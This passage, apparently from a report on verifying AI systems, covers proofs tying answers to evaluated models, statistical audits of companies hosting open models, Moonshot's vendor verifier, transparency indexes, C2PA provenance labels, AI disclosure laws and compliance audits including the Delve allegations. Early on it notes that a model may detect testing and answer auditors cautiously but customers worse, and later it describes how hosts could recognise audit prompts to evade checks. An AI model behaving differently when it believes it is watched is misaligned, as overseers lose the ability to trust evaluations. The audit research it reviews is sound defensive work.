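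Someone therefore has to connect the commitment to a model that people have reason to trust. Anyone can do this for an open model by downloading the weights and recomputing Sable's commitment. For a closed model, an evaluator with inside access, such as METR, could test the model and sign a statement that the commitment belongs to it. Proofs would then let customers confirm that the evaluated model had answered them, so one slow human evaluation would cover a large number of replies.

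Valid proofs of benchmark scores don't stop a developer from publishing only its best scores. Requiring developers to commit to their tests in advance would help more with this than a faster prover would.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently during official tests than on the road. Proofs would make it difficult for a developer to commit a similar fraud by passing a test with one set of weights and answering customers with another. But an AI model may be able to detect on its own that it is being tested. The same committed weights could then produce cautious answers for the auditor and worse ones for customers, with a valid proof for each.

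## Public tests of companies that host open models

Few companies that sell access to AI models will prove cryptographically which model answered a request. If the model is open, customers can check without the company's help by downloading the public weights, running the same prompts and comparing the answers.

Many companies host open models, which means they run the models on their own computers and usually charge by the token. In October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts that sold access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot also sells access, but *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing a model's weights lets its developer distribute it through companies that run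 it on their own computers.

Hosts compete on price, and they can cut costs in ways that customers can't see, because the output still looks like ordinary text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A host might advertise a model with 405 billion parameters but serve one with 70 billion, or compress the weights, and it might do this only when its servers are busy.

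### Comparing a host with the original weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was the first large check of these hosts. For each of 20 to 25 prompts, it collected about ten replies from the host and as many from the original weights, then tested whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets. It compared sets of replies rather than looking for identical answers because a model's output is partly random, so it will answer the same question differently each time.

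The test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where their characters match. Suppose two replies from the original model match at 60 positions on average, two from the host match at 70, and a reply from the original model and one from the host match at 55. The test statistic is 60 + 70 − 2 × 55 = 20. If the host were serving the original model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

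To test whether 20 is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If almost none of the random splits gives a figure as high as 20, the two original sets of replies probably came from different models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 of the 31 model-company combinations differed from Meta's weights. Chance can't explain that many failures, since a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 0.3 of 31 services that matched Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Testing one service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The researchers disclose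 this in the paper and state that no host saw the results before publication.

A failed test shows that a host's replies differ from those of the original model, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. A host could fail because it compressed the model or added its own instruction to every prompt. Replies from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of such differences and accuracy on programming problems.

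### Telling cheating from harmless differences

The test is much weaker against a host that cheats only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed model with replies from the original, the test did no better than chance if 20% of the replies came from the compressed model. Simpler methods also failed. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time at distinguishing a compressed model from the original, no better than guessing.

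Honest hosts' outputs also differ because of rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose its most likely word.

The method requires the host and the auditor to use the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor runs the host's reply through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token was from being the copy's choice. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and rounding causes only small gaps in most of the rest. Compressing the model to four bits per weight causes larger gaps, and the method detected this compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

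Few hosts let customers set the seed in a way an auditor can reproduce, so Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of a small Llama model with randomness switched off. Groq's replies were close to the original model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the compressed format it advertised. The other three hosts diverged more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template for laying out conversations, which probably accounted for much of the difference. Using an older template isn't fraud, though customers might want to know about it.

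TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the host's text. It scores each reply by how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce it. An honest host's unusual settings tend to raise or lower all of its scores somewhat, so the test adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still stand out, since a substitute model is more likely to produce a few with very high scores. On 26 services that the researchers had reason to think honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

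### How many replies to check

If a host sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and a check always detects that model's replies, the chance that 60 random checks find at least one such reply is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on how many requests the host handles, so a customer needs no more checks for a very large host than for a small one. The same arithmetic applies to proofs of randomly chosen replies.

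Real checks miss some altered replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of checks an auditor needs as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud, ε is the share of altered requests and q is the chance that a check catches an altered reply. If δ and ε are both 5%, the auditor needs about 60 checks when every check is perfect, and about 300 when each catches only one altered reply in five.

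If a check wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, 60 checks of an honest host will produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. The auditor therefore can't treat one flag as proof that a host is dishonest, and has to show that there are more flags than an honest host would produce.

An auditor with 200 perfect checks would almost certainly catch a host that alters 5% of requests, but real tests are less reliable. For the same number of requests, *API-TAIL* reports a median detection rate of about 55%, with a range from 0% to 96% depending on the substitute and how the auditor sent the requests. When the host altered 10% of requests, the median was 99%. In the hardest case, the host replaced a quarter of the replies with those of the model's previous version, and the test detected this only 7% of the time. The test is still a clear advance on two older ones, including an adapted version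 of Model Equality Testing. Neither ever detected 10% substitution when the researchers held them to the same false-alarm standard. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on the auditor's own GPU.

### Moonshot's test of its own hosts

The best-known public test is the *K2 Vendor Verifier* from Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 models, which compares other hosts of the models with Moonshot's own paid service. Customers had complained about K2's tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, for example to search a database. Moonshot found large differences between hosts and said customers often chose hosts by speed and price, overlooking accuracy. The differences also affected K2's benchmark results, so other companies' mistakes could make Moonshot's model look bad.

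Moonshot sends each host 4,000 requests and checks, among other things, whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does. If Moonshot's model calls a tool on 1,300 requests, the host's on 1,200, and both on 1,000, the similarity score is 2 × 1,000/(1,300 + 1,200), or 80%. Moonshot's own service scored only about 84% when compared with itself, because of the model's randomness, so Moonshot set the pass mark for the K2 0905 model at 80%. The pass mark for the newer K2 Thinking was 73%.

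The other measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. Moonshot published these results, among others, for tests on 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Correct format, K2 0905 | Correct format, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Groq | 100% | Not listed |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | Not listed |
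| vLLM (free software) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (free software) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

On K2 0905, Groq scored 69.5% for similarity and Nebius scored 50.6%, both below the pass mark. Chutes and NovitaAI fell below the pass mark for similarity on K2 Thinking. Groq's results show why Moonshot needed both measures, since every call its model made was in the correct format but too many came at the wrong time.

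The table includes vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many hosts use to run models. On K2 0905, several weak hosts scored about the same as these programs, which suggests that the hosts had simply installed the standard software. Moonshot's perfect score depends on more than the weights. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's service has an extra component, the "Enforcer", that stops the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered. A host could therefore run the right weights and still score 76%.

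Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and it directed readers to its own paid service in the notice adding K2 Thinking to the test. But it released the testing program and half the requests, so a host that thought its score was unfair could rerun much of the test.

### Did the hosts improve?

An engineer reran the test on vLLM, and only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The engineer traced most of the failures to how vLLM laid out conversations for the model. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and it turned empty messages into stray code. Its program for reading tool calls also rejected some that had slightly irregular labels. The test led Moonshot to correct the template it had released with the model, which was partly at fault, and successful calls rose to about 1,000.

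It is less clear how much the published scores changed hosts' behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts scored only 61% to 72% for similarity in Moonshot's early results. By mid-November, 10 of the 12 outside hosts of K2 0905 were passing, though the two sets of figures may not use the same measure. Hosts also tend to improve without public pressure. Clark (2025) writes in *Provider Variance* that they usually need some weeks to get a new model running well.

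The same difficulty arises with another open model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and within a week the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published benchmark scores that varied widely by host. Willison (2025) notes that by 20 August the firm had updated the scores to reflect hosts' fixes, and Clark reports that the gap had narrowed considerably by September. Hosts made the fixes soon after the scores were published, but nobody has a comparison group of hosts whose scores stayed private.

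Clark works for OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced an option that sent requests only to hosts with good records on tool calls. Clark pointed out that OpenRouter's data resembled Moonshot's, but OpenRouter had been collecting its own data since August, so it might have introduced the option even without Moonshot's data.

In March 2026, OpenRouter made this kind of routing the default for requests with tools (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). It now reassesses hosts about every five minutes and moves those with unusually poor results to the back of the queue. The failure rate for tool calls fell by 88% for one model, GLM-5, and by 16% for another, DeepSeek V3.2. Customers got better service because OpenRouter sent their requests elsewhere, so these figures don't show that any host improved. Because the system compares hosts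 with each other, it would miss a fault that most of them shared.

Moonshot AI has since replaced its test with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, announced in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* and released alongside the K2.6 model. The verifier adds tests of image processing, long answers and programming, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and works with the makers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the causes. It promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement gave scores only for Moonshot's own service.

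EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* builds Moonshot's test into a general testing toolkit, and *Vendor Verifier* applies similar measures to other developers' models.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A dishonest host could serve the real model only to testers. Cai and colleagues point out that it could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and send any matches to the real model. Half of Moonshot's requests are public, so a host could easily recognise them. A host could also look for an auditor's habits, such as asking the same question repeatedly or switching off randomness, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

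The best defence against hosts that behave well only during tests is to make the tests look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes asking the host each question only once and repeating the questions on the auditor's own copy of the model. Customers can also test with their own private prompts. OpenRouter goes further by checking the format of every tool call that passes through it, but a host could still substitute a cheaper model that makes tool calls correctly and gives worse answers.

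If hosts let customers set the random seed, an auditor could check any past reply, so a host would risk being caught whenever it cheated. Hosts could also run models in sealed hardware, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest answer, but both options require the host's cooperation.

There is little evidence so far that hosts evade tests. Clark doesn't believe that any host on OpenRouter has deliberately lowered a model's quality, though OpenRouter depends on those hosts for its business. Oliva puts more blame on the software that reads tool calls than on compression, and notes that Moonshot itself distributes K2's weights in a four-bit format. If most faults are honest mistakes, hosts have no reason to hide them, and even a crude public test will find many.

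Unofficial resellers of closed models may be less honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of them with the developers' official services. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official service.

### Why this worked without a law

No law required any of these tests, and the hosts didn't have to agree to them. As with Petri, anyone who can pay for the replies can run one, and the price is low enough that customers and academics can afford it.

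Public weights give everyone the same standard for checking a host. Two auditors may disagree about whether a platform has taken reasonable measures against a risk, but they can both download Llama and run it. Customers can't do this with closed models. Karvonen and colleagues recall that a bug in Anthropic's service made its models noticeably worse for weeks before the company found it, and customers had no original weights to compare with.

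Customers can also switch hosts easily, since many hosts sell the same model. Jin and colleagues found in their experiment that people weren't suspicious enough of missing information, but OpenRouter avoids this problem by switching hosts for its customers. A customer who has never heard of the K2 Vendor Verifier still benefits when OpenRouter moves a poor host down the list.

Finally, Moonshot had a reason to pay for the testing. It argues that if users can't tell a weak model from a badly run one, "trust in the open-source ecosystem will inevitably collapse". It benefits when every host runs K2 well, and also when customers decide its own service is the safest choice. It has much less reason to fund a test of whether K2 itself is safe, and a host that perfectly reproduced a dangerous model would pass all of these tests.

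## What developers disclose voluntarily

A test like Moonshot's can show whether a host runs a model properly, but not what data went into the model, what it cost to build or who tested it for dangers. Outsiders usually learn these things only if the developer publishes them. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured how much developers publish, though its researchers can seldom check whether the information is true. Many developers have also backed Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a signed history to an image or video, which anyone can check with free software.

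### How the index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), led from Stanford University, scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other products are built on. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each adequate disclosure. The current version has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens once people use it.

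*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on transparency. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score rose by nearly ten points after the developers had a chance to object or add information.

A point shows only that a developer has published an answer, which may not be true. IBM, for example, said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Nobody outside IBM can confirm this without seeing its accounts. A developer can also earn some points by saying it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

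A few indicators do require evidence that others can reproduce, and developers score poorly on them. Twelve of the 13 developers published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for risk tests. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a model's score comes from memorized answers.

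Six developers did not write their own reports, so the researchers searched public sources for the information and had an AI agent do the same. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that the researchers had found on eight indicators but found additional information on 13. It was better at picking up facts scattered across many pages than at reading one long technical document closely. The researchers still had to check its results, because some looked relevant but weren't.

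### Why the average fell

| Edition | Developers scored | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven developers, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Most of the 17-point drop in 2025 comes from a change in which developers were on the list. The nine developers that appear in both of the last two editions went from an average of about 55 to 49, a fall of five or six points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five developers that left had averaged more than 60 the year before.

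Even the smaller fall doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

Developers that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54 in 2025, while the others averaged 25. The method accounts for some of that gap, because a developer can reveal things that no outsider could find. But the developers that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use, so they were probably more open already. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the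 share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 also came partly from the method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) was the first edition to ask developers for reports, and developers used these reports to publish new information on about 17 indicators on average. Even so, the index prompted real disclosures.

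Some developers have become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The true decline in transparency is therefore greater than zero and probably well below 17 points, but the index can't measure it precisely. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website.

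### What developers keep to themselves

Developers earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, 25% for disclosing how people use their models, and 26% for disclosing computing power. They earned 69% for their usage policies and 75% for the safeguards they offer to customers who build on their models. Ten of the 13 developers disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

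Developers withhold some information because they fear lawsuits. A developer that lists its data sources may give copyright holders evidence against it, and Wan and colleagues think that publishing the results of risk tests could also increase a developer's legal liability. Developers also withhold information to keep it from competitors. Anthropic said for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantages. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

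Developers have more choice than these plausible reasons suggest. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM may have had less to lose, since a rival would learn less from a $10 million model than from a frontier model. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

### Customers and reputation

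The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM advertises its models as having "enterprise-grade trust". A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use is less likely to ask for a list of data sources.

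This explanation is based on very few companies, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored only 39. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. Customers in some markets seem to reward disclosure but not require it.

Project leader Rishi Bommasani initially hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The results suggest that it has motivated them less than he hoped. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking at the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

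A company can also avoid ranking last by not taking part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to write reports and received no score. A reader who followed the unravelling argument would assume the worst about them, but a newspaper reporting the ranking will probably lead with the company that came last.

### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

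The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public and it could have kept the others in private. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and others hardly develop models. The commitments were also worded so loosely that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "empower" its trust and safety team.

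High scores are also hard to interpret. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and earned those points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, and many of them earned points by following the Content Credentials standard. Since these scores came from the companies' own documents, they show that companies had adopted the standard, but not that people watching an AI-generated video would learn that it was AI-generated.

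Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, perhaps six months later. Content Credentials allow more direct verification, because an outsider can test each file.

### A signed history for each image

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for free. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) reports that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and that it had 120 member companies by May 2024.

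Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes a manifest, a short record of facts such as the time and the device.
2. It hashes the image, adds the digest to the manifest and signs the result. A certificate links the signing key to the camera's maker.
3. If the photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record of the edit.
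4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures and certificates, which exposes any unsigned change.

An image generator can do the same but record that AI made the picture. Anyone can then check the claim without asking the developer for anything.

The check establishes only the file's integrity, and even that has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard lets a signer leave some parts of the file out of the hash, so the check misses changes there. The paper also criticises advocates of C2PA for overstating what the technology delivers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a valid signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or prove that the scene is true. If a photographer points a signing camera at a screen showing a fake image, the resulting photograph will still carry a valid signature.

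Camera makers and software companies have widely adopted the C2PA standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, and Adobe has built it into its editing software. *Dream machine* (2026) also lists Sony, Nikon and Canon cameras. OpenAI and Google attach credentials to AI-generated content, and TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports.

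### What happens after upload

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether viewers ever see these records. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its credentials included the words "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description that they had to click to open and that didn't mention AI.

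The test used a single video, but larger tests also found that platforms often failed to label AI content. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved.

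| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% |

Whether platforms labelled AI-generated content depended largely on which company's model made it. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Meta's own generator didn't seem to add credentials at all, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee.

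Outsiders have also checked whether the records are present at all. OpenAI said that all Sora videos carried C2PA data. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports that downloaded videos had the data only if they lacked the visible watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that the download button preserved the data but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. Anyone with a Sora video and a free checking tool could have discovered this, but outsiders have no comparable way to check IBM's $10 million.

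### Why the record gets lost

Labeling AI content depends on several companies. The generator has to attach a provenance record, the download has to preserve it, and the platform has to read it and display a label. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, viewers will see a label on only about 41% of AI content (0.8⁴). Platforms usually re-encode uploads, which destroys the record unless an engineer has arranged to keep it. Taking a screenshot also destroys the record.

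One remedy is to put an invisible watermark in the picture itself. A watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive copying, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* suggests using it to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. This works only if the platform, or someone else, looks for the watermark. When The Washington Post ran its test, OpenAI and Google both had software that could detect their own watermarks, but neither had released it to the public.

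Platforms gain little from labelling AI output. They pay for the engineering, and a label may make a popular post less appealing, while most of the benefit goes to viewers and to people whose pictures are genuine. Joining the coalition is much easier and looks good to regulators. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes labelling as part of a "grand bargain" in which developers are fairly free to build general-purpose AI tools if they help people recognise the output. Developers can satisfy much of that bargain by attaching a record to the output, whether or not anyone sees it. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

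Viewers put little pressure on companies to label AI-generated images, because they can infer almost nothing from a missing label. If one image in ten in a feed is AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, about 7% of the unlabelled images are still AI-generated, not much less than the 10% in the whole feed. Most genuine pictures also have no credentials, so missing credentials don't show that an image is AI-generated.

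People also have good reasons to remove a record. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker gives her name when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the footage's signed record could identify her.

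Even when a platform reads a video's credentials and labels it as AI-generated, viewers can't verify that disclosure if the platform then deletes the record. They have to rely on the label because they can't inspect the evidence or see who signed it.

The standard may have better prospects as proof that something is real. A news agency wants people to believe its pictures, so it has a reason to preserve the record all the way to the reader. *Dream machine* lists Nikon's support as part of the workflow for the Associated Press and Reuters. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article about disinformation in Ukraine, sees the standard's role shifting from exposing fakes to authenticating real footage.

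### What the law now requires

Some labelling is now mandatory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. People who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must also label them clearly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

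In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for complying with the AI Act. The prospect of enforcement has already changed what some developers do. Masnick attributes Anthropic's decision to watermark its models' text to the EU's rules. Wan and colleagues expect a similar effect on developers' transparency index scores, because the Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject they have been most secretive about.

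California timed its law to start on the same August date as the EU's. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says developers must put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public detection tool. The law at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment enacted on 30 September removed that threshold immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

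Provenance labels usually disappear when content is posted to a platform, and California's next requirements address this. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in posted content, show users whether AI made or altered the content, and let them inspect the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. Requirements for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin a year later. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Total penalties would be small for a company the size of Meta if regulators count one violation a day, but much larger if they count every unlabelled video.

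Private citizens can't sue under the California law, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general and on city and county lawyers. Their job should be easier than that of the New York officials who enforced hiring audits, who had to establish how much weight an employer gave to a score. A lawyer in California can upload a marked video and see whether the label appears. Journalists can run the same test and send in the results.

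## Security certificates and AI insurance

From January, California can fine a large platform that fails to show where an image came from. Companies also obtain evidence from each other without a law requiring it. A large business can refuse to buy software until the supplier provides an outside auditor's report on its security. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, meeting a recognised standard can decide who wins a contract with a large company or a government. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* adds that some customers use these audit reports to decide whether to keep a supplier.

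These buyers can interpret a failure to disclose more easily than a job applicant in New York can. They ask every bidder for the same document, and a bidder that will handle their data can't plausibly claim the request doesn't apply.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

Many buyers ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, which only a certified public accountant can issue, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor examines whether a company's controls over customer data are suitably designed and working, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains. One control might be a rule that departing employees lose access to customer records within a day. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor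 also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, for example by checking when access ended for a sample of the employees who left.

A SOC engagement produces a detailed report with an auditor's opinion, meant for readers who understand the system well enough to judge the auditor's findings. The AICPA insists that the report is not a certificate, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* makes the same point. Many companies still advertise it as a badge.

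ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Among other things, the auditor looks at who is responsible for AI, how staff assess its risks and what they do when something goes wrong.

A first SOC 2 report typically takes several months and costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Insight Partners' *Behind the Investment*, though Insight was explaining its investment in a company that promised to do it faster. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no standard price, because the work depends on the size of the company and what it does with AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The number of AI developers with either document is hard to count, partly because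 companies share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers.

Neither audit tests how a model behaves. A developer could hold both documents and sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, as long as its access controls worked and its staff had followed the company's procedure for assessing that risk. Both documents are useful evidence about the company, but a buyer cannot validly infer from them that the model is safe, however carefully the auditors worked.

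### Software that collects the evidence

Companies used to prove their controls by sending the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Dozens of vendors now sell compliance-automation software, which connects to the company's systems and continuously gathers the evidence on a dashboard that the auditor can read.

The software can make the audit better as well as cheaper. Suppose 250 people left a company last year, and five of them kept their access by mistake. An auditor who checks 25 departures has about a 41% chance of finding any of the five. A program that reads every record will find all five, and can catch each one the morning after the person leaves, while the mistake is still easy to fix.

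But someone has to notice if the company has no rule about contractors' access. AAFCPAs' *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026) warns that the tools can't determine whether a company chose the right controls or whether its evidence would satisfy a careful auditor. Staff also still have a lot of work to do, such as rewriting generic descriptions of controls to match what the company does. AAFCPAs is an accounting firm and earns money from judging controls and evidence, but the limitation is real. Singapore's testers encountered it too when choosing the tests took more skill than running them.

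Most vendors aren't CPA firms, so they can't sign SOC 2 reports. Some refer their customers to accounting firms that can, and a vendor with many customers can become an accounting firm's main source of work.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through this process in days. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator, raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, and said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance, reports that some customers paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package covering a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the security standard ISO 27001 and sometimes the US health privacy law HIPAA.

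In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve of selling fake compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, used firms that approved reports without properly checking them, and told customers they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements.

The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, DeepDelver was a group of former customers who had compared notes. The group said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. It also said drafts already contained the auditor's test procedures and conclusions.

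Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network. It called templates a normal part of compliance work. In a later statement, Delve accused its critics of using fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and of ignoring more than 600 automated tests in its software.

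Templates are reasonable for a company's written policies, since many small software firms need much the same password rules, but they don't explain why a draft would contain a test result before the auditor had run the test. However, the leaked reports were drafts, and an auditor could have run the tests later and corrected the text. The auditors' working papers would largely resolve whether this happened, because they should record which evidence each auditor examined and when.

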